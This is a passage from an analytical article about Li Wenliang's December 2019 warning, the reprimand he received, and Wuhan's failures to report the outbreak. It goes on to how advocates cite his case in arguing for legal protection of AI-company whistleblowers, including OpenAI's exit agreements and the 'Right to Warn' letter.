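# Li Wenliang's COVID-19 warning as a precedent for silenced warnings about AI

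## Li Wenliang's message, the police reprimand and the official reversal

Li Wenliang was an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital. On 30 December 2019 he told a group of former classmates that his hospital had patients with what looked like SARS. The illness turned out to be COVID-19. Four days later the police made him sign a letter that called his message untrue, and five weeks after that he died of the disease. Chinese officials then withdrew the letter and declared him a martyr. His case is now a standard example of a silenced warning, and people cite it when they argue about how warnings of danger from AI might be treated.

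Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, broke out in China in late 2002, reached Hong Kong in 2003 and killed nearly 800 people. The word was therefore a loaded one for a Chinese doctor to use in 2019, when Li typed it in a group chat on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. WeChat group chats are private, but any member can post a screenshot elsewhere. Li was an ophthalmologist, not an outbreak specialist, and a member of the Communist Party. He had moved from the eye clinic to the eye ward three weeks before.

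The fullest record of the case comes from the National Supervisory Commission, China's top anti-corruption agency, which sent investigators to Wuhan the day after Li died. They questioned officials and hospital staff and collected more than 240 documents. Xinhua (2020), the state news agency, released their report on 19 March, along with a long interview with a leader of the team. But the report is the government's account of its own officials' conduct, and it differs in places from the account Li typed from a hospital bed.

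### The evening of 30 December

At about 17:30 a colleague sent Li material about patients with an unexplained pneumonia. At 17:43 he forwarded it to the WeChat group of his medical school year. He wrote that 7 confirmed SARS cases from the Huanan fruit and seafood market were in isolation in the emergency department at one of his hospital's sites. He attached an 11-second video of a lung CT scan and a laboratory result that listed "SARS coronavirus" as positive with high confidence. The laboratory result had come originally from Ai Fen, who ran that emergency department. The group had about 150 members, according to *Coronavirus*, a South China Morning Post tribute published a year later.

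At 18:42 he posted again, saying the latest news was that the infection was definitely a coronavirus and that its type was still being determined. He asked his classmates not to share this outside the group and to tell their families to take care.

Within the hour, Li's second message turned the firm diagnosis in his first into an open question, without fully retracting it, since SARS is itself a coronavirus. Han (2020), in *受训诫的武汉医生* ("The reprimanded Wuhan doctor"), interviewed Li anonymously for the Beijing Youth Daily on 27 January, in writing because Li could barely speak. Li said that his opening line, "7 confirmed SARS cases", was not very accurate. He said most of his classmates were frontline doctors and he had wanted them to protect themselves. He also said he had known that posting about a public health event was risky.

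On 7 January scientists identified the virus as a new one, related to the SARS virus but distinct from it. Li had therefore misnamed the virus, though he was right about its family, and the advice to take precautions was sound.

Li had asked for discretion, but a classmate took a screenshot, and within hours the messages had reached other provinces. There they circulated alongside two internal notices from Wuhan's health commission that had leaked the same day.

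### The hospital, the health commission and the police

By Li's account, he got a phone call at 1:30 a.m. on 31 December ordering him to the health commission, where his hospital's leaders were in an overnight meeting. He waited in another room until the meeting ended, and then they asked him where his information came from. A department head drove him home after four. During the day, the hospital's supervision office called him in two or three times, asked again about his source, and asked whether he recognised his mistake in spreading a rumour. The report by the Commission's investigators omits the night-time summons and begins with a talk at the hospital that morning. In both accounts, the hospital then made him write a statement about what he had done.

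*On the Third Anniversary of the Passing of Dr. Li Wenliang* (Barmé and Goldkorn, 2023) includes an English translation of Li's self-criticism. Li first faults himself for lacking the political awareness that a Party member should have. He then quotes the state's rule that provincial health authorities announce outbreaks, and concludes that as an individual he had "no right to provide any information", let alone information that was wrong. Such self-criticisms follow a set form, so this one is poor evidence of what Li believed, but it is much better evidence of which rule his superiors thought he had broken.

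The hospital took no further action. Li told Han that his superiors had mentioned a penalty but never imposed one. The investigators also found that he kept his job, his licence and his shifts.

At 13:38 on 31 December, the health commission issued a public notice reporting 27 cases of viral pneumonia. It said that investigation had so far found no clear human-to-human transmission and no infected medical staff. Roach and Shan (2020), an economist and an investor who otherwise defend the local response as prompt, call the statement about transmission "a mistake that would haunt China". According to the Commission's investigators, the police relied on the notice, along with the laws on infectious disease and public order, when they acted against people who had posted about SARS.

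On 3 January, after a call from the Zhongnan Road police station, Li arrived there with a colleague at about 13:30. The deputy head, surnamed Yang, assigned the interview to an officer surnamed Hu, who normally did office work, and an auxiliary officer sat in. Li said that it had been wrong to post about SARS and that he would be careful in future. He left after 14:30 with his own copy of a reprimand letter (*xunjieshu*). Hu had written two officers' names at the bottom, his own and that of Xu, who had not taken part. Some newspaper reports, including The Guardian's *Chinese inquiry exonerates coronavirus whistleblower doctor* (2020), said that police "detained" Li, which seems too strong because he was at the station for only about an hour.

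The advocacy group Human Rights in China has translated the letter. Under "illegal activities", the police listed only that Li had made untrue statements in a WeChat group about seven confirmed SARS cases. They did not mention his update at 18:42. They told him that he had seriously disrupted social order and had broken the law on public security penalties, without citing a specific article of it. They asked whether he could stop the illegal behaviour, and Li wrote that he could. They then asked whether he understood that the law would punish him if he stayed stubborn, refused to repent and carried on. He wrote "Understood", and put a fingerprint on each answer.

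The letter imposed no fine or detention but in effect threatened both. In his self-criticism, Li had already quoted the provision that would probably apply, Article 25 of the penalties law, which lets police detain or fine people who spread rumours to disturb public order.

It is unclear whether Li was one of the eight "rumour-mongers" of Wuhan, as many accounts say. The dates suggest he was not. Wuhan's police announced on 1 January that they had summoned eight people over false posts about the pneumonia, but the Commission's record shows no contact between Li and the police before 3 January. (Human Rights in China dates the announcement to 3 January but places Li's letter "two days later", which fits only if the announcement came on the 1st.) Sixth Tone's *‘Rumormonger’ Doctor Who Raised the Alarm Says He Has Coronavirus* also reported that the police said at the end of January that they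 had only "educated and criticized" the eight and had not warned them, whereas Li's letter is explicitly a warning. However, the police said the eight had called the pneumonia SARS, which is exactly what Li did. The police never named the eight, and the Commission's investigators did not address the question. The eight were not the only people the police spoke to. Caixin's *More Wuhan Doctors Say They Faced Official Backlash Over Virus Warnings* (2020) reported in February that two more doctors said police had reprimanded them too.

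### Illness, publicity and death

Li went back to the eye ward. On 6 January, he admitted an 82-year-old patient, who developed a fever the next day and died of COVID-19 on 23 January. Li fell ill on 10 January. These dates are the Commission's and are the best available, because its investigators had the medical files. Li, writing from memory, put the patient's arrival at about 7 or 8 January. China Daily's *Sixteen COVID-19 rumors about China (Part One)* (2020) says he caught the virus in "mid-January", which cannot be right, because he already had symptoms by then. He probably caught it from the 82-year-old patient.

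Li told Han that none of the doctors on the ward had worn masks before the patient's fever. On 30 December he had worried that the disease might be contagious and had avoided the underground, but he had not thought it had much to do with an eye department. He also said that doctors had asked to test the patient for the virus and could not get permission. The investigators instead attribute the lack of tests to the hospital having no approved laboratory until 27 January.

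By the time that laboratory opened, Li was in intensive care and his case was becoming public. Han's interview appeared with a picture of the reprimand letter but without Li's name. On 31 January Li posted the letter on Weibo, a public microblogging site, with an account of what had happened. The same day Caixin, a Beijing news magazine, published the interview with his best-known line. In Caixin's *Whistleblower Li Wenliang* (2020) he says that "there should be more than one voice in a healthy society" and that he does not approve of using public power to interfere too much. He had no plans to take the police to court, and it mattered more to him that people knew the truth.

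Li's first coronavirus test, on 28 January, was negative, but a second on 31 January was positive, and he announced the result on Weibo the next morning.

On the evening of 6 February, Li's heart began to fail. At about 21:30, a state-owned newspaper reported that he had died. At 0:38 on 7 February, the hospital posted that it was still trying to save him, and at 3:48 it announced that he had died at 2:58. Many readers suspected that officials had prolonged the efforts to save him for political reasons. The investigators quoted the doctors in charge, who said they had thought only of saving a young colleague.

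Overnight, grieving Weibo users began to demand an apology to Li from Wuhan's government under one hashtag and free speech under another. Censors soon deleted both hashtags. Other users posted "can't" and "don't understand", the reverse of the two answers in the letter. According to *瘟疫下中共宣传指令的时间线* ("A timeline of Chinese Communist Party propaganda directives under the plague"), a Chinese-language compilation of leaked orders to the media, editors were told on 6 February to send no push alerts about Li, open no discussion topics and gradually move the story off the trending lists. It also lists a one-line order from 7 February not to use the term "whistle-blower" in any kind of report.

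### The reversal

The official line had begun to shift before Li died. On 28 January the social media account of the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, carried an article about the eight. Quartz pointed out that a judge wrote the article and that it was neither a ruling nor an official statement. The judge argued that if the public had believed the "rumour" at the time, worn masks and avoided the wildlife market, that might have helped to control the disease. The judge also argued that the authorities should be tolerant when information is basically true, the people who spread it mean no harm and no serious harm results. But the judge still wanted criminal punishment for people who invent death tolls or recklessly attack the national government's handling of an epidemic.

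Some later accounts wrongly date the court's comment to 4 February. The error probably comes from Caixin, which wrote on 31 January that the court had spoken "Tuesday" and reprinted the story on 6 February, after another Tuesday had passed.

In their report of 19 March, the Commission's investigators found that Li had not meant to disturb public order. They called the reprimand letter "improper" and the procedure irregular, and advised Wuhan to have the police revoke the letter and hold those responsible to account. Within hours the police did so and apologised to his family. Yang, the deputy head of the station, received a demerit and Hu a warning, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* report on the apology.

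By then the state had already begun to honour him. On 4 March the National Health Commission and other departments decided to commend Li as a model health worker, although the police reprimand treating him as a lawbreaker stood for another two weeks. China Daily's *Did China detain Dr Li Wenliang and other whistle-blowers?* (2020) records that he was named a martyr on 2 April and awarded a national youth medal on 28 April.

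The investigators did not concede that Li had been right. Their spokesman said in the question-and-answer release that Li had forwarded the material without checking it, before experts had reached a diagnosis, and that part of it was inaccurate. He added that the law sets strict procedures for reporting, verifying and publishing news of an epidemic. The first point is correct, since Li had held the material for about a quarter of an hour and had seen none of the patients. The second is weaker, because a rule about who announces outbreaks to the public is hard to apply to a message sent to a closed group, even one of 150, whose members were asked to keep it there. The police also judged Li's message against a notice that was published the day after he wrote and contained a worse error than his.

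The finding on intent also weakens the police case more than the investigators acknowledged. Article 25, in the wording Li copied out, concerns people who deliberately disturb public order. If Li had no such intention, it is hard to see what offence the police could reprimand him for. The report does not identify the law that the station misapplied, an omission that The China Project's *CCP report on death of Dr. Li Wenliang scapegoats Wuhan police* noted at once.

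Readers were angriest that the punishment fell on low-ranking police. One of the most popular comments on Weibo, quoted by The Guardian, asked how the police "at the very bottom" could be left to bear the burden when they had only carried out orders. The report supports that reading. According to the report, Wuhan's police looked into the SARS posts in line with the city's arrangements for controlling the pneumonia, which places the decision well above a neighbourhood station. Yet the only penalties announced that day fell on two people who worked in one. The spokesman promised further inquiries into officials who had responded slowly to the epidemic, but not into who had wanted the posts stopped.

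The release ends with a warning that "hostile forces" had labelled Li an anti-establishment hero, although he was a Party member. China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, read this as the leadership claiming Li as its own. This seems to have had some success. About two years later, two anthropology researchers showed 20 Chinese citizens videos about Li for Sapiens' *How Dr. Li Wenliang Went From a Whistleblower to a National Hero*. A 69-year-old woman in Beijing called him a hero for telling others about the virus and did not mention the reprimand. A 50-year-old man thought Li had pushed the health system to solve a problem.

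### Whether Li was a whistleblower

For the comparison with AI, a whistleblower is a person inside an organisation who discloses a danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Chinese officials deny that Li was one. China Daily argues that he never reported anything to the health authorities or openly warned the public, and that another Wuhan doctor, Zhang Jixian, had reported the pneumonia through her hospital three days before his message. The Foreign Ministry repeated the denial in May 2020, in Xinhua's *Reality Check of US Allegations Against China on COVID-19* (2020), and added that nobody had arrested him.

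The order of 7 February banning the word shows that these denials served a purpose. But people with no official role have said much the same. Roach and Shan consider Li brave but his actions "relatively unremarkable", and they regard Zhang as the real whistleblower. Li also rejected the label. According to the South China Morning Post's *Dr Li Wenliang*, he was upset at first that his post had leaked, and only later came to think it had spread because people were worried about public health.

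However, Li did tell doctors elsewhere about a danger known inside his hospital. They might soon have such patients themselves, and could at least wear masks. His message meets the definition if protecting oneself counts as acting. It does not if the listener has to be able to investigate or to warn others, because Li told nobody of that kind and asked his classmates to keep quiet. Whoever took the screenshot spread the warning more widely, and it did reach people. One man in Wuhan wrote afterwards that he had read the leaked post and bought a box of N95 masks before they ran short.

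## Other warnings in Wuhan and what the delay cost

Some warnings in Wuhan came before Li's message, and some were more accurate. In late December, doctors at four hospitals reported the same pneumonia, some through their superiors and some in chat groups. Several of these warnings reached the city's health authorities but went no further. News of the pneumonia got out of Wuhan mainly through leaks.

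### The doctors and the laboratories

Zhang Jixian ran the respiratory department at the Hubei Provincial Hospital of Integrated Chinese and Western Medicine. On 27 December she reported three patients with unexplained pneumonia, all from one family. *COVID-19 and China*, a 2020 chronology by the Congressional Research Service for the US Congress, records that she later told state media three relatives were unlikely to fall ill at once "unless it is an infectious disease". Her hospital told the district disease-control centre, and the city's centre investigated the same day, according to Xinhua. On 29 December the hospital reported four more patients, all linked to the Huanan market. That evening the health commission's experts had patients moved to Jinyintan, the city's infectious disease hospital.

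So for two days the official route worked. But Zhang got no feedback on her reports, according to Huang in *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*. In *Dali Yang* (Peaple, 2024), an interview with the political scientist whose book *Wuhan* (2024) reconstructs these weeks, Yang points out that the family had never been to the market. Officials soon defined a case by exposure to the market, which excluded the three patients who were Zhang's best evidence of contagion.

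Li's hospital had sent lung fluid from a 65-year-old patient to a genomics company in Guangzhou, which phoned on 27 December to say it had found a new coronavirus. The hospital therefore had the correct diagnosis three days before Li passed on an incorrect one. Huang writes that on 1 January a provincial health official ordered the company that had first sequenced the virus to stop testing, destroy its samples and keep the results secret.

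Ai Fen, the emergency department head whose laboratory result Li forwarded, shared it through official and private channels on the afternoon of 30 December. After reading it at about 16:00, she phoned the hospital's public health and infectious disease departments and told the head of respiratory medicine in person. She then circled the finding in red and sent a picture to a former classmate at another hospital and to a group of colleagues. The picture reached Li, who did not know her, in less than two hours. On 2 January a senior hospital official gave Ai what she called "an unprecedented and very severe rebuke" and told her not to discuss the pneumonia with anyone, even her husband. She obeyed, and later said she regretted it.

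Two more doctors warned colleagues that evening. At 19:39 Liu Wen, of Wuhan Red Cross Hospital, told a work group that SARS was "basically confirmed" and that nurses should keep away from the area around the market. His hospital told him the next day not to spread rumours. In early January the police called him in, questioned him and took his fingerprints, but did not give him a reprimand letter. At 20:43 Xie Linka, a cancer doctor at Wuhan Union Hospital, warned her colleagues of an unexplained pneumonia "similar to SARS" and advised them to wear masks. The police phoned her around 3 January and politely told her not to spread false information. Nothing in her message was false. She had not named a virus or claimed a confirmed diagnosis, so it is hard to believe that the police were only correcting errors.

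### How the news reached Beijing and Geneva

In an urgent notice sent at 15:10 on 30 December, the Wuhan health commission asked hospitals to count the unexplained pneumonia cases they had admitted in the past week and email the figures by 16:00. Someone posted the notice online at 15:22, more than two hours before Li wrote to his classmates. A second notice, on how to manage such patients, went out at 18:50 and was online within about ten minutes. Nobody has publicly identified the leakers. If they worked in the health system, they fit the definition of a whistleblower better than Li does, because their disclosures reached people who could investigate.

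One of those people was probably Gao Fu, the director of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC). He spotted the material online and raised the alarm, according to an economist who has defended the agency. Gao declined to answer questions about it from The New York Times, whose report the NZ Herald reprinted. Late that night the National Health Commission in Beijing ordered experts to leave for Wuhan in the morning, according to The Japan Times (2020). Disease surveillance does not seem to have been working at this point, since the Congressional Research Service dates Wuhan's own notification of Beijing to 31 December, after the leak. Huang, however, counts the quick dispatch of experts as a sign that it was working.

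The notices were dry, but journalists took an interest in them because of Ai's photograph of a laboratory report with "SARS" circled in red, which spread overnight, partly through Li's message. On the morning of 31 December, the financial news outlet Yicai phoned the health commission's public hotline, confirmed that the notices were genuine and published a story at 10:16. At 12:59 Wuhan time, 39 minutes before the city's first public statement, a machine translation of that story appeared on ProMED, an American service that circulates early reports of outbreaks. The Japan Times quotes the reaction of Marjorie Pollack, the ProMED editor who issued the alert: "Oh, hell, this is SARS revisited".

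Staff at the World Health Organization (WHO) headquarters in Geneva saw the ProMED post and told the Beijing office to ask the Chinese government about it. The office formally requested verification on 1 January. The International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs such alerts, give a state 24 hours to answer. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, dates the first briefing by Chinese officials to 3 January. The treaty also requires a state to report a possible international emergency without being asked. Chinese officials say they informed the WHO's Beijing office on 31 December, but the WHO's emergencies director, Michael Ryan, said in April 2020 that headquarters had first learned of the outbreak from ProMED.

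Taiwan's disease-control agency also emailed the WHO on 31 December. It said news sources had reported at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia in Wuhan and that the patients were in isolation, and asked for more information. Li's first message included both details, but this proves little because Zhang had also reported seven patients. The Independent Panel found that by 1 January, Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced that they would screen arriving travellers.

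### Why the direct reporting system did not carry the signal

During SARS, local leaders in China had been slow to pass bad news upwards, so in 2004 the government opened a direct reporting system. A hospital enters a patient's details into a computer, and officials in Beijing can see them within hours. Doctors who cannot identify the disease can still report it as "pneumonia of unknown etiology", meaning of unknown cause. In July 2019 more than 8,200 officials took part in an online drill, and that year Gao said that, because of the system, there would never be another SARS incident.

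Wuhan's hospitals did not use the national disease-reporting system for the first cases. By 30 December the city's local disease-control offices had counted 25 patients, but the health commission was collecting its figures by email. The NZ Herald reports that hospitals also answer to Communist Party bureaucracies and had fallen into the habit of asking local health officials before filing anything awkward. Yang gives a structural reason as well, which is that a city's disease-control centre reports to the city's health commission, and the commission to the city government, so none of them works for the agency in Beijing. Cheng (2026), in *Wuhan*, a review of Yang's book, summarises the book as arguing that institutional norms, rather than technical faults, produced an "organizational climate of silence".

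That is probably right about Wuhan, but the system also worked poorly where politics wasn't involved. Xiang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, placed surveillance officers in two hospitals in Anhui province for three months in 2016. The officers screened 2,619 patients admitted with acute respiratory infections and found 335 who met the definition of unexplained pneumonia. Doctors had reported none of them to the national system. In 76% of the interviews about these patients, the doctor said that one reason was not knowing the system existed. An earlier study, *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology*, had also found that the system was consistently underused, with reports rising above a minimum only during outbreaks that were already known.

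One of the 335 cases resembles Zhang's. A doctor took it to his supervisor, who took it to the department's director. It then passed the hospital's expert committee and reached the local disease-control centre, which had it tested for influenza. The test was negative, and nobody entered the case in the national system. The doctors in Wuhan were more alert than most of those in Anhui, and their reports also reached the local authorities. The officials who by then held the reports were responsible for knowing the rules, so ignorance cannot explain what happened next. Yang told The New York Times that the local health administration "clearly made a choice not to use the reporting system".

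### From 3 January to the lockdown

Some of the first cases finally went into the system on 3 January. That day, a district official told the doctor who handled reports at Li's hospital to file cases only after notice from superiors, and the health commission set criteria that counted patients only if they had visited the market or had close contact with someone who had. Yang says some leading experts feared that a wider definition would mean too many tests in the flu season. But in two later studies cited by the Independent Panel, only 55% to 66% of early confirmed cases had a known link to the market. Requiring such a link therefore risked missing a third or more of the patients, whose cases could show that the virus was spreading elsewhere.

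Reporting cases then became even harder. Huang reports that provincial officials deleted two cases filed by Zhongnan Hospital on 9 January, and that from 12 January city and provincial experts had to confirm each new case before the provincial health commission could approve it. By his account, the direct reporting system was down from 10 to 24 January. The Associated Press' *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* (2020) cites internal bulletins showing that the national agency registered no cases from 5 to 17 January. The two accounts agree about the second week of January but not the first. The Associated Press could not establish whether local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them.

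The public figures were misleading as well as incomplete. Wuhan announced 44 cases on 3 January and 59 on 5 January. The city's legislature then met for five days, and the health commission published no updates during that time. On 11 January the commission cut the total to 41 and said there had been no new infections since 3 January. The number stayed at 41 through 16 January, while the provincial legislature was meeting. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that 1,723 people in Wuhan had fallen ill by 12 January.

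Meanwhile, hospital staff were catching the disease. A doctor at Xinhua Hospital had it by 6 January and one at Zhongnan Hospital by 8 January. Xinhua Hospital responded by holding a meeting about keeping the news out of the media. According to Ai, when one of her nurses fell ill, hospital officials had the diagnosis changed from a suspected viral infection to something vaguer. Infected staff are strong evidence that a disease passes between people, and local officials kept this evidence from the experts Beijing sent on 8 January. The experts concluded there was no clear sign of human-to-human transmission.

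Laboratories also held back the virus's genetic sequence. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced the virus by 2 January, but no sequence was public until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai published its own. The Shanghai health authorities closed that team's laboratory the next day for "rectification", without giving a reason. The Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) describes frustration inside the WHO over such delays, while the organisation praised China in public.

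On 13 January Thailand confirmed the first case outside China, in a traveller from Wuhan who, Huang says, had not been to the Huanan market. The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was "the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003", in the words of a memo quoted in The Standard's *China memo pointed to virus spreading between people*. The public received no such warning for six days. On 18 January more than 40,000 households in one part of Wuhan held their annual potluck banquet. The mayor later said it went ahead because transmission between people was judged to be limited, so the city's reassurances seem to have misled its own government as well as its residents.

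Outside experts ended the silence. On 17 January Yuen Kwok-yung, a Hong Kong microbiologist, emailed China CDC about a family in Shenzhen who had infected one another. He then joined a team led by Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his work on SARS. On 19 January the team met hospital staff in Wuhan who gave scripted answers, but Zhong learned that one patient had infected 14 staff at Wuhan Union Hospital. Deccan Herald's *25 days that changed the world* describes the trip as more political than medical, because Zhong already knew the virus was spreading between people and health officials in Beijing had lacked the standing to challenge Wuhan's officials. Zhong announced human-to-human transmission on 20 January. Wuhan closed its transport links at 10:00 on 23 January, after about five million people had left the city.

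### Lost information and frightened doctors

Punishing people who raise an alarm can suppress their warning and stop others from speaking or from protecting themselves.

The first harm was small in Li's case, because everything in his messages was online within hours and officials in Beijing, Geneva and Taipei all knew of the outbreak about a day later. In January, officials in China suppressed the information that patients were infecting one another, that staff were falling ill and that people with no link to the market had the disease, none of which was in Li's messages.

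The second harm is harder to measure and probably greater. National television carried the police announcement about the eight "rumour-mongers", which Yang told the Associated Press was "truly intimidation of an entire profession". Ai's silence after her rebuke is the best-documented example. But doctors at Zhongnan Hospital kept filing cases, and its president kept lobbying city and provincial leaders. The announcement frightened more people than Li's own reprimand letter could have, because hardly anyone outside his hospital and the police station knew about the letter until the end of January.

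Yang says that the leadership of Li's hospital tried to stop its doctors from wearing masks, which would have put staff at risk even if the police had never called anyone in.

### What earlier action would have saved

*Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, Nature, 2020) gives the most widely cited estimate of the delay's effect. One co-author worked at Wuhan's disease-control centre. The paper's model tracks how many people in each of 340 Chinese cities can catch the virus, are incubating it, are infectious, or have recovered or died, and it moves people between cities each day according to smartphone location data. When fitted to the real epidemic, the model gave about 114,000 cases in mainland China by 29 February, with an interquartile range of 77,000 to 165,000. The team then reran it with all the measures (travel bans,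 finding and isolating cases, and limits on contact) starting earlier.

The table matches their results to events in Wuhan, counting back from the lockdown. The case numbers after the first row come from applying their percentages to the 114,000.

| Lockdown date | Cases by 29 February | Cities affected | What was happening in Wuhan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 January (actual) | 114,000 | 308 | Three days after Zhong's announcement |
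| 16 January | 39,000 (66% fewer) | 192 | Two days after Ma's confidential warning |
| 9 January | 16,000 (86% fewer) | 130 | Provincial officials delete two reported cases |
| 2 January | 6,000 (95% fewer) | 61 | Ai's rebuke, with 27 cases announced so far |

The pattern is exponential growth. If cases multiply by about 2.7 a week, doubling roughly every five days, then acting one week earlier leaves 1/2.7 of them, or 37%. Acting two weeks earlier leaves 14%, and three weeks earlier leaves 5%, close to what the full model gives. Li wrote his message 24 days before the lockdown. By the same arithmetic, a lockdown on the day he wrote would have prevented about 97% of the cases.

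That calculation does not measure the cost of silencing Li, because it assumes that the government would have immediately imposed the most drastic quarantine in modern history on the basis of a few dozen cases and a laboratory report that named the wrong virus. No government would have done so, and Yang agrees that nobody could have locked down a city of more than ten million right away. He argues more modestly that the mere mention of a SARS-like virus would have led people to take precautions, and that officials could have closed off particular neighbourhoods. The model cannot test the effect of such precautions, which are closest to what Li advised, because Lai and colleagues did not assess personal hygiene or protective equipment.

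The estimate gives a rough upper limit on the harm done by the police action. The true figure is probably much lower, because the case definition, the political meetings, the deleted reports and Beijing's six days of public silence also contributed to the delay. The one-week figure is the easiest to attribute to a particular decision, one in which the Wuhan police had no part. National officials knew enough to act by 14 January, when Ma gave the warning, nine days before the lockdown. The Associated Press estimated that more than 3,000 people caught the virus in the six days before the public was told.

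The model has other uncertainties too. Its middle range for the one-week figure runs from 50% to 82%, and it relies on data from the outbreak's early phase. It also covers only mainland China up to the end of February, so it cannot show whether earlier action would have prevented the pandemic. In the model, finding and isolating cases prevented more infections than reducing contact did. Johns Hopkins' *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, an appraisal of the study, notes that the travel restrictions came too late to change the total much. The most effective measure therefore depended on doctors being able to report patients, which Wuhan's officials had made difficult.

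### The problem for any repair

In 2020 the Chinese government promised to fix the reporting system, as it had after SARS. The obvious fix is to let doctors bypass local officials when they report cases, and China had already tried something similar. During an outbreak of H7N9 bird flu in 2013, the authorities let doctors report unexplained pneumonia without an expert committee's approval. Xiang and colleagues record that doctors filed 1,118 reports in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years. Laboratories could not keep up, and the committees regained their veto.

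Nearly all such reports are false alarms. None of the 311 patients tested in the Anhui pilot had bird flu, and the paper on the pilot estimated that full reporting across China would produce hundreds of thousands of cases a year. It therefore proposed narrowing the criteria so that fewer patients would qualify. That was a sensible response to overloaded laboratories, but in January 2020 a narrow case definition hid the spread of the virus in Wuhan. Yang argues that China had the laboratories to test more widely while the numbers were still small, and that the public health leadership should have done so "rather than to say, 'Oh, that's too much work.'"

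## How the case is used in arguments about AI warnings

Li's case reached arguments about AI mainly through whistleblower advocates. They began citing it on the day he died, and several of their organisations now want a law to protect people who work on AI. Writers on AI risk seem to mention him rarely.

### Who uses the case, and for what

On 7 February 2020, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, an American law firm that represents whistleblowers, argued in *Coronavirus Whistleblower Suppressed by Chinese Officials, Tried to Warn of Epidemic* that silencing Li had let the virus spread faster and that whistleblowers everywhere urgently needed protection. In April, Brown, a board member of the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, cited Li in *Protection of whistleblowers vital during COVID-19* as a lesson in not "shooting the messenger". Abazi, in *Truth Distancing?*, counts Li and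 Ai Fen as the first people in China to blow the whistle on a possible pandemic.

Some of these accounts give Li more influence than he had. In *The year of Covid-19 whistleblowers*, written for the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, Orr said that Li "started a chain of events that informed the world". But the health commission's notices had begun to leak before Li wrote his warning, and other people were also passing on Ai's laboratory report. Wilmoth, the law firm's managing partner, published an article whose headline suggested that China could have prevented 95% of infections by listening to the whistleblower. That figure is Lai and colleagues' estimate for imposing every measure three weeks early, and Li had not called for any such measures.

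The same circle now campaigns for AI workers. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* calls on Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which the National Whistleblower Center endorses (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). Transparency International's American branch signed a letter from the National Whistleblower Center (2025) against any federal measure that would override state AI laws. Whistleblower Network News, which Wilmoth publishes, displays Popovich's *Remembering COVID-19 Whistleblower Dr. Li Wenliang on Chinese Social Media* (2021) under a banner demanding protection for AI whistleblowers. But these groups base their case for the bill mainly on a 2024 dispute at OpenAI, not on Li.

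Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, draws a different lesson and sees the case as an argument for public forums where strangers can see a warning and test it, which is a separate matter from protecting whoever wrote it. Users of PTT, a Taiwanese forum similar to Reddit, noticed Li's reposted message, and Taiwan began inspecting passengers from Wuhan the next day. Tang has said that Li "literally saved the Taiwanese people". According to a talk transcribed by PDIS, Tang's former office, forum users voted the message up and "collectively fact-checked" it.

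Other writers use Wuhan as evidence about authoritarian government. Tufekci (2020) argued in *How the Coronavirus Revealed Authoritarianism’s Fatal Flaw* that China's leader, Xi Jinping, probably did not know the crucial details, because surveillance and censorship made it harder for him to learn what was happening. That may be true of December, but Ma Xiaowei's confidential warning shows that national officials knew a good deal by 14 January.

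Drexel and Kelley (2023) made a similar argument about AI in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*. They mention doctors whom the Chinese government harassed and detained over COVID-19, though not Li by name. They argue that the danger of AI accidents is greatest in China because officials there hide bad news to protect their careers, and censorship then stops the public from learning from accidents. They want the United States to restrict the flow of easily weaponised AI research to China and to watch Chinese laboratories for safety problems, but they do not propose protecting whistleblowers. The whistleblower groups, by contrast, think an American company might treat a warning much as the Wuhan authorities treated Li's.

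### The argument in steps

No prominent writer seems to have set out the full argument from Li to AI insiders. The following version is a reconstruction from the uses above and from the campaign for AI whistleblowers:

1. People inside an organisation see a danger before anyone else does.
2. The organisation gains by keeping quiet about it.
3. When the organisation punishes one person for speaking, many others stay silent.
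4. The public therefore learns of the danger late.
5. So the law should protect people who give a warning before anyone has proved them right.

The closest AI counterpart to Li's case is the dispute at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years, mainly on forecasting, and resigned in April 2024. On 11 May he confirmed on the internet forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company. He expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth by refusing. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, reports that news outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

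On 17 May Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation of the agreements. They barred people who signed from ever again criticising OpenAI, doing anything that might damage its finances or reputation, or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned). OpenAI seems to have used such terms since 2017. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained why nobody outside had heard of them: "until Daniel Kokotajlo everyone signed, and then they could not talk about it".

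OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the next day that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the terms that allowed it, but Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them. OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had never cancelled vested equity and never would. It also promised to drop the clause from its standard exit papers and to release people who had signed from their promise not to criticise the company, unless that promise was mutual. More than 500 people may have signed, and AIWI knows of five who have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

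Anthropic had put similar terms in its standard severance agreements. One of its founders, Sam McCandlish, said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

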